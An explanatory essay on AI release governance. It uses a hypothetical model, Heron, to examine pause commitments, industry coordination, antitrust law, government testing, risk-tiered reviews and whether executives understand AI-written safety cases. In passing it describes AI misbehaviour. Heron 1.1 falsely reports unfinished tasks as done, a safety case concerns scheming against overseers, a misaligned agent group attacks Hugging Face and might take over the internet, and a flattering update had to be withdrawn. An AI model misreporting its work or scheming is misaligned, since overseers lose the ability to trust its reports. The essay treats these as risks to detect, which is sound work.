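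Anthropic also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also ambiguous, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Some safeguards that the old policy pointed towards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible", and expects that achieving it would require help from national security agencies.

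One objection is that Anthropic gave up the promise before it had been tested. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". OpenAI and Anthropic have since withstood short pauses, but Anthropic's argument is about a pause that might last years, which nobody has tried.

A standard that depends on what rivals do can also fail when every company is willing to be careful. If all of them adopted Anthropic's rule, each would wait for strong evidence about the others before accepting a stricter standard. One company has to accept the stricter standard first, and Anthropic's old promise committed it to do so.

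Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would give it a reason to argue that its model added little risk even when that was untrue. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred. They were less worried than other critics, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

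They also listed the costs. Breaking a public promise would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and perhaps brought in regulators. A pause by a leading company would have been a credible warning to governments, and a report that admits the risk is too high but justifies going ahead won't cause the same reaction. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and might now weaken theirs without publishing as much in return.

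Their preference for honesty is reasonable if Anthropic would certainly have broken the promise. But a promise still puts some restraint on a company that might break it. Under the old policy, a safety officer who thought Heron's safeguards inadequate could point to a written rule, and the chief executive would have had to use the exception and defend it. Now the officer has to win the argument about Heron on its merits, unless Heron falls below the minimum standard.

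A lone company can also raise other companies' standards by setting an example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies later added filters for biological weapons. Recruiting is one way this works, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from someone with a stake in it, but it fits the dates of the frameworks. The method should work best for practices that are easy to copy and that recruits can see, and less well for a long delay, which is hard to copy and hard for recruits to see.

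### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement called "MisAnthropic", whose central claim was that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI among the signers. Some signers want AI to advance more slowly and others want it to advance faster.

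The critics accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it retreated from its commitments. Their main evidence was that it had dropped its promise to pause. They also objected that Anthropic was moving towards AI that improves itself, a technology it had warned about, and alleged that it had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

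The charge about the pause is partly right. The commitment always had an exception, but as GovAI's researchers point out, Anthropic let people believe it was binding. The charge about legislation matters more for the question of rivals. A company that says it can't be careful alone should push hard for rules that bind everyone, and GovAI had already found Anthropic's efforts weaker than its own argument required.

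Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement point by point. In October, Amodei had replied to a similar list of complaints from Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode, which included the dropped promise. Calvin had also objected to a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei's reply listed costly choices, including delaying the Mythos model, filtering biology questions very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In his November essay, Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

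These choices are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses. They don't replace the promise, because Anthropic made each one voluntarily and could choose differently next time. Amodei's statement that the company would stop has no threshold, test or named decision-maker.

### The call to slow down together

If no company can sustain a long pause alone, the alternative is a common standard. Amodei (2026) argued for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk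 if companies used the time well.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He didn't propose to stop training.

The idea had been spreading among the companies' own staff. In July more than 1,000 employees, including Amodei, signed a petition on the subject. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the signers wanted the tools to make a pause possible, not a pause itself, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

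Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Hassabis had proposed an industry body that would test frontier models before release, and Musk had suggested that rivals review each other's models. Under Musk's suggestion, a rival reviewing Heron would have good reason to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them, and it would learn what Heron could do before customers did.

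President Trump rejected the idea, replying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times newspaper saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Money is also an obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated that about 40% of the stock market depended on optimism about AI.

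Other critics doubted Amodei's motives or his method. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that the rules he wanted would protect large companies from new competitors, who couldn't afford to comply. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agreed with him that the race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf's companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), pointed out that Amodei's concern hadn't been strong enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. It also criticised the comparison with bank examiners, whose findings matter because regulators can impose serious penalties.

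Verification may be the hardest problem. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the plan with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre training a more powerful model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes could see the difference from inside. That could work among American companies that agree to it, but it is hard to imagine China accepting American evaluators, or the United States accepting Chinese ones.

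The call has changed very little so far for Heron's safety officer. The officer can quote a chief executive who publicly favoured slowing down, which might help in a close argument. But Altman and Musk endorsed the idea in social media posts, and no company has agreed to a speed limit that would delay a launch.

### May rivals legally agree to wait?

American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less. According to Lawfare, if a court treated a coordinated pause as a restriction on output, the pause would be illegal per se, so the companies couldn't defend it by showing that it had good effects. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, also worries that companies might divide up the market or share information that helps them avoid competing. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

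Lawfare describes a detailed scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who pause work on similar models until somebody has investigated the problem and reduced the danger. If one of Heron's models failed such a test, its officer would no longer have to answer the objection that customers would buy from a rival. The legal risk depends on how much the scheme commits companies to. A binding version would help the officer most, but it would probably also carry the most legal risk.

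Sharing information is easier to defend than pausing, but the old rules for it suit AI badly. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), until the Biden administration the two agencies treated an exchange as safe if a third party managed it, it had at least five participants, and the information was more than three months old. If Heron's makers found that a common training method taught models to hide failed steps, a rival that heard three months later might already have released a model with the same fault. Faster sharing isn't necessarily illegal, but a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

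Companies can ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a plan. ProMarket notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic the department quickly cleared several joint efforts to supply medicines and protective equipment. Clearance doesn't rule out later action, but makes it much less likely. AI companies could request the same treatment for a narrow plan, such as telling one another within days when a safety test fails. In February 2026 the antitrust agencies also opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors.

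Competitor clauses mostly avoid the legal problem. A company that reads a rival's system card and decides alone to match the safeguards has not made an agreement with anyone. This may be one reason clauses based on observing rivals have appeared before any joint pause. OpenAI is closer to the legal risk because its representatives told reporters they had discussed pausing development with companies including Anthropic and Google, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

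### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Two weeks after dismissing fears about AI as a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Six executives signed with him: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended but did not sign.

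The one-page accord asks each company for four layers of protection. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes them:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the auditors' reports and ensures that the company deals with what they find

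This arrangement is close to the three lines model with an outside auditor added. It would require the most change at companies such as Meta and SpaceXAI, whose published frameworks don't create an independent safety officer.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while one hired a demanding evaluator and the other a lenient one. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text leaves open the possibility of making it law later.

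Under the accord, the board committee would receive reports from the people who tested the filter, so Heron's officer would have a way to reach the directors. The officer could also fairly argue from the accord that a known fault needs a remedy. But the accord doesn't require the launch to wait for the remedy, and it sets no penalty for a company that launches anyway, though a state attorney general might argue that the company had misled the public.

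### Government testing before release

In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It set up a voluntary review of models up to 30 days before public release, according to the blog post *artificial intelligence policy* (2026). It also directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The White House had cancelled a signing ceremony in May after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, reportedly warned Trump about where a voluntary review could lead.

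The government set up the review in early August, but its terms were still unclear in September, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). The main civilian body for this work is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and can't block a release. It isn't publicly clear how the center and the NSA now divide the work.

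Suppose Heron's makers gave the government the model 30 days before launch. They would have only 26 of their 56 days to prepare it, so they would need to settle on a near-final version much earlier. That might help the safety team, because engineers would have less time for late changes. But if the company's testers found the fault in the biology filter two weeks before launch, the government would already have spent 16 days testing a version that the company was about to change.

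The government also knows things about foreign hackers that no company does, so its tests could find faults that Heron's makers would miss. But the review concentrates on cybersecurity and national security. It might not cover whether Heron deceives its users, and a chief executive could still tell the safety officer that the government had found no problems.

### From voluntary floors to law

Only a law would let a safety officer who wants to delay a release tell the chief executive that every American rival has to wait too. In November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the pace of frontier AI development.

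Anthropic's actual draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, was narrower. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes an explanation from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who wrote that the ideas about pace were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. The bill aimed to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request.

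This power would make Heron's officer much stronger. An evaluator's report on the leaky filter could become evidence in court, so the chief executive would have a reason to fix the fault before the report was written. The rule would also cover Heron's American rivals. Calvin objected that the bill set an enormously high bar for blocking a model. The bill would also have overridden parts of state law. Cimino replied that Congress should override states only with a very strong federal standard, and promised to revise the draft.

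An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China belongs to the G20, so the compact could apply to companies that no Western law covers.

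It is still only a proposal, and its announced topics don't include the timing of releases. Heron's officer would benefit mainly from the disclosure of incidents. If a rival had to reveal that its biology filter had failed in use, the officer could show the chief executive a real example of what the extra tests were meant to prevent.

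## Can reviews be made faster without being made weaker?

Even without a law that makes every company wait, a safety officer can reduce the conflict between safety review and release by shortening the review. This works well for changes that are small, easy to test and easy to undo. For a new, more capable model, a company can save time mainly by starting the safety work earlier. Cutting more time than that means releasing the model with less evidence about its safety.

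### Does outside approval make software safer?

In many companies, a team that wants to change a live software system needs permission from a senior manager or a committee called a change advisory board. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a survey of almost 1,000 people by a research programme at Google, found that respondents whose organisations required such permission for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It found no evidence that requiring permission was associated with fewer failed changes. Extra approvals were associated with larger and less frequent releases, which failed more often. The likely reason is that teams facing a slow committee save up their changes, and a bundle of 30 changes is harder to check than one, and harder to repair when something breaks.

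The 2.6 figure needs some discounting. Respondents rated their own organisations, and an organisation that has had failures may add approvals because of them. DORA also counts speed as part of performance, so a step that slows a team down lowers its score almost by definition. The statements in DORA's *Survey Questions* are about approval for "all significant changes" or for production changes in general, so they don't cover companies that send only their riskiest changes to a committee. *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the 2018 book *Accelerate*, mentions that in earlier research of this kind, approval for high-risk changes alone had no significant correlation with performance.

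For *Implementing Technology Change*, the Financial Conduct Authority, a British financial regulator, analysed 23 firms' own records of more than a million changes they made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of those the firms had classed as major. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected nothing all year.

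A reviewer who approves most requests can still be useful. The risk managers at the bank Berg studied approved most of what they saw, yet prevented many defaults. But a board that never refuses anything has to show that teams prepare better because of it. The FCA doubted that these boards worked as a control.

The FCA's other results are mixed. Firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer and milder incidents, as DORA would predict. So did firms whose oversight arrangements were more than a year old. Firms that did more of their work in the DevOps style, where one team builds and runs the software and releases it often, had slightly more failures, though the sample was too small to be conclusive.

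The lesson about the size of changes applies better to AI companies than the finding on approval does. A failed payment system is usually obvious quickly and hurts the firm that runs it, but many of the harms an AI model could do would be slower to notice or would fall on people outside the company.

### Sorting changes by risk

DORA's *Streamlining Change Approval* recommends checks by colleagues and automated tests for most changes, and flagging high-risk changes early so that they get more attention. If every change goes through the same process, reviewers have less time for the ones that need thought.

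OpenAI's compliance document already describes a scheme of this kind, under which the company may run "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model. For models under the EU's AI Act, it does a new risk assessment and updates its report on the model if it has reason to think its earlier case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because more training has materially changed what the model can do. Every six months it also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code. But somebody has to decide that a change is immaterial before doing the work that would show whether it is.

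Heron's makers could make that decision depend on facts instead of on an engineer's opinion of the risk:

| Class | What puts a change here | Review | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | No new training, tools or permissions, and no weaker safeguard | Automated tests, a few hours | A colleague |
| Minor | A short period of extra training on tasks Heron already does | All automated safety tests, then three days with 1% of users | A safety researcher outside the product team |
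| Major | A new training run, new tools or permissions, or a weaker safeguard | Full release review, eight weeks | The chief executive and the safety officer |

Six weeks after launch, customers complain that Heron gives up too easily on spreadsheets. Engineers train it for two more days with a reward for finished tasks and call the result Heron 1.1. It has no new tools and the same biology filter, so it goes into the minor class. This classification is wrong because the extra training has also taught Heron to report some tasks as finished when it has skipped steps.

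The automated tests give the company its best chance of catching this. Testers run the old and new versions on 5,000 tasks each. The old version falsely claims to have finished 50 of them, and Heron 1.1 falsely claims 80. If the two versions were equally honest, a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time. On 500 tasks, the expected result would be about five against eight, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Nobody could check 10,000 results by hand for a minor update, so automation makes the larger test possible as well as saving time.

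Under the scheme, a clear fall in any safety score moves the update to the major class, and only the safety officer can move it back. The company needs to choose the threshold for a clear fall carefully, because with 30 separate scores and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, about one harmless update in four would trigger at least one. Testers should repeat a failed test on fresh tasks before anyone starts an eight-week review.

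They also need to choose the right version for comparison. If each of ten updates raised the rate of false claims by 0.2 percentage points, no single increase would stand out from chance, but together they would raise the rate from 1% to 3%. Comparing each update with the last version that had a full review, instead of the last one released, would reveal the drift.

Tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for, as OpenAI learned when it had to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update. Heron 1.1 might also have an unexpected fault that appears in one task out of 20,000, such as deleting a column it can't interpret. If Heron handles ten million tasks a day and the company first releases the new version to 1% of users, they would run into the fault about five times a day. If complaints and monitoring picked up 30% of cases, the company would have a 99% chance of noticing at least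 one within three days. It could then send those users back to the old version.

Finally, the company could give a full review to one minor update in ten, chosen at random, to measure how often the sorting goes wrong and tighten the rules if necessary. This wouldn't catch many individual mistakes. If one minor update in ten belonged in a higher class, and the company made 40 minor updates a year, four random reviews would find at least one mistake only 34% of the time. Over three years the chance would be 72%.

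At the British banks and insurers, major changes were more than twice as likely to cause an incident as changes in general, so the firms were fairly good at picking out risky ones. But by the FCA's figures, major changes caused about 2,600 of at least 13,767 incidents, less than a fifth. Most incidents came from changes the firms had not considered major.

### Meta's automated reviews

Meta has tried risk sorting on a much larger scale. NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments for changes to its apps. Staff had previously reviewed these changes for privacy and safety problems. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would confirm that it had met the requirements.

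Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to teenagers. In October 2025 the company cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automated checks had replaced much of the manual work.

The plan surely made launches quicker. Its effect on safety is much harder to judge because there seems to be no public count of how many changes the system sorted wrongly. Meta said it was auditing the automated decisions, and the results would be the best evidence available if it published them. The plan also has a weakness that Heron's scheme avoids. The team that wants to launch supplies the answers and then vouches for the fixes, so a team that misunderstands its own product may get an instant approval based on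 wrong information. Once a company has dismissed its reviewers, it also has fewer people who could notice the mistake.

### Testing earlier and reusing evidence

Testing during training saves calendar time without removing any tests. If Heron's makers had tested a saved copy every week, they might have found its skill in biology halfway through training and built the filter while the training continued. They would still have had to repeat the important tests at the end.

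If engineers test Heron early and adjust the training after each result, they gradually fit it to the tests, and its final scores make its behaviour look better than it is. The safety team should therefore keep some tests hidden from the training team and use them only on the finished model.

A company can also reuse an earlier model's safety case and review only what has changed. This works as long as the old case's assumptions still hold, and it is easy to overlook one that doesn't. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week attempt to build on a safety case published by Google DeepMind, which argued that its AI could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly working against its overseers). In the exercise, RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work next to people, wanted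 a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 model to write its software.

RobotCorp could not rely on that case, even though the model was the same. The case covered Google's internal use of the model and assumed Google's own oversight. Barrett and colleagues also defined "severe harm" as more than $1 billion in damage, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. A review of the differences therefore has to include how people will use a model and what it can access, as well as changes to the model itself. If Heron's makers connected it to customers' email without any new training, a comparison of the old and new models would show no difference, but most of the old safety case would be out of date.

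### The case for releasing sooner

The best argument for speed is that real use reveals faults that tests miss. Even if testers had known to look for deleted columns, a 5,000-task test would have had a 78% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 20,000 tasks. Users also do things that testers don't imagine, and some harms appear only when many people use a system at once. OpenAI, for example, thinks that monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. Waiting another month before releasing anything delays the discovery of these problems by a month.

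Small, frequent releases also make faults easier to trace and undo. If only the spreadsheet training has changed, engineers know where to look, and they can go back to the earlier version without losing six months of other improvements. Firms at the FCA's workshops stressed that plans for going back have to be thorough and tested in advance. For Heron, that means keeping the old version running and practising the switch to check that customers' software still works with the old model.

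This argument is strong for updates like Heron 1.1, where the harm is modest and the company would soon hear about it. It also applies to some extent to larger releases, since even a long review can't reproduce the variety of real use. In both cases, the company has to be able to stop the harm after noticing it.

Withdrawing a model prevents new harm but doesn't undo harm already done. If Heron has given someone instructions for a weapon, that person still has them. Barrett and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they considered taking down RobotCorp's coding agent, because code it had written might already be in products that customers had bought. A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw it.

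A staged release is also a poor way to learn about rare disasters. Suppose Heron would help one user in ten million to make a weapon. If it eventually has 100 million users, about ten would get that help. Releasing it to 1% of users first would reach one million people, and there is about a 90% chance that none of them would get the help, so the first stage would probably look safe. Starting small limits the harm during that stage, but a first stage without incidents would hardly justify moving to the next one. Robinson's objection to learning by trial and error is strongest here.

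Releasing a model first to vetted customers makes the first stage safer because they are less likely to misuse it. For the same reason, the company learns little about how criminals would use the model, so it would still need red-teamers to imitate them.

None of this helps with harm that occurs before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face, so Heron's scheme would also have to cover internal use. Giving a test version access to the internet or to the company's own code would count as a major change, even if it took an engineer five minutes.

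### What happens when a date forces the decision?

Since 1992, drug companies in the United States have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promises to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for urgent drugs and ten months for most others (12 until 1997). Researchers can therefore study hundreds of safety decisions made under time pressure, along with years of records on what happened to patients afterwards.

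The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Urgent drugs had a six-month deadline, and one still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to just over a twelfth of its peak. Approvals had not bunched like this before the law set the deadlines.

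Whether the rushed drugs were less safe is more disputed. Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported in 2008 that they were, but the FDA then found errors in the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures show that 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 other drugs. A severe safety problem meant that the drug left the market or received the strongest kind of warning label. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

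The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the urgency of the drug and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new severe warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected both, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had been an FDA economist when he disputed the 2008 study, so he was not a neutral critic, but his objection is plausible. The corrected 2008 percentages amount to only about 13 drugs with severe problems in the rushed group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few could change the result a lot.

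Evidence from a different kind of deadline makes it more likely that the effect is real. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.64% of drug approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double an ordinary month's share. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays, though no law required regulators to finish by then. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more reports of harmful effects, including deaths. They were not more novel or complex than other drugs, and companies didn't seem to have timed their applications to reach regulators when they were rushed. The reports are an imperfect measure, because doctors and patients report only some harms.

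Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not count the lives saved by earlier access, so they did not conclude that the rush was harmful overall. If regulators are normally too cautious, a little haste could help patients, but that would not be a good reason to be less careful only in December.

These studies don't show that short reviews are dangerous, because Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, including some that the FDA had approved sooner. If the association is real, the problem comes from working to a deadline. The researchers suspect that the last stage suffers most, when officials discuss a drug's remaining risks and decide what to tell doctors about them. The equivalent stage for Heron is the final week, when executives weigh the residual risk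 and staff finish the system card.

Cohen and colleagues suggest holding some drugs approved in busy periods for a second look before final clearance. An AI company could adapt this by giving a second full review to any model it approves within a week of the announced launch date. A second review held a month after launch would help only with harms the company could still undo. For the most dangerous abilities, the company would have to delay the launch until the second review was done.

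### Can executives understand evidence that AI has written?

AI systems can now draft much of the evidence for a release, which removes one of the slowest parts of a review. But people don't read or think any faster. If an AI system wrote a 400-page safety case for Heron in an afternoon, the chief executive might still have only two days to absorb it.

Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case can no longer be taken as evidence that the people behind it understand the system. In the past, they could not have written one without that understanding, but an AI system can now produce a document that seems coherent when nobody in the company understands the argument. Tight schedules make this worse by leaving less time for anyone to ask questions.

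One proposal is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make a particular decision and gives evidence. It covers four subjects: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why the company faces this decision and not a different one. The person should be able to reason through each subject, explain it, predict how it would change if the facts changed, challenge it and revise it.

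Nobody can do this for every page, so the statement allows "warranted deference". The chief executive may rely on a statistician's judgement of Heron's honesty tests, for example, but has to explain why that trust is justified. The executive also lists what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. Not knowing how the test software works may be harmless if only the result matters. But if the whole case rests on what the tests assume about users, an executive who doesn't know those assumptions has to learn them, justify relying on someone else or refuse to decide.

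Barrett and colleagues also propose tests with deliberate friction. The decision-maker might have to defend the case without AI help, or respond to an AI-written argument that sounds right but contains a logical flaw.

The evidence that this works is thin. A team of four, including a research leader and the method's inventor, tried it on a fictional company, RobotCorp. They devised the tests of understanding but did not give them to a decision-maker, so nobody knows whether a person who passes makes better decisions. Two results were encouraging. Team members who had built the safety case found gaps in their own understanding when they wrote their statements. Trying to justify using the coding agent also led the team to change its decision from deploying the agent to first investing in more controls and evidence. But people trying out a new method for a research project have more patience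 than an executive with a launch in two days.

Deference can also pass through several people. The RobotCorp exercise left open how a chief executive could justify trusting a technology chief, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the engineers. If the engineers rely on an analysis that an AI system wrote, there may be nobody in the chain who understands it. A sensible rule would require every chain to end with someone who can defend that part of the case unaided. If the company can't find such a person, it should treat that part of the evidence as missing, however well written the document is.

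A company could easily test the executives who approve its releases by planting a known error in a copy of an AI-written safety report, perhaps by swapping two test results, and seeing whether they notice before they sign. The safety officer would hold the correct version, so no real launch would depend on the outcome. If the executives found only two of ten planted errors, the company would know that it was reviewing models faster than they could understand them.
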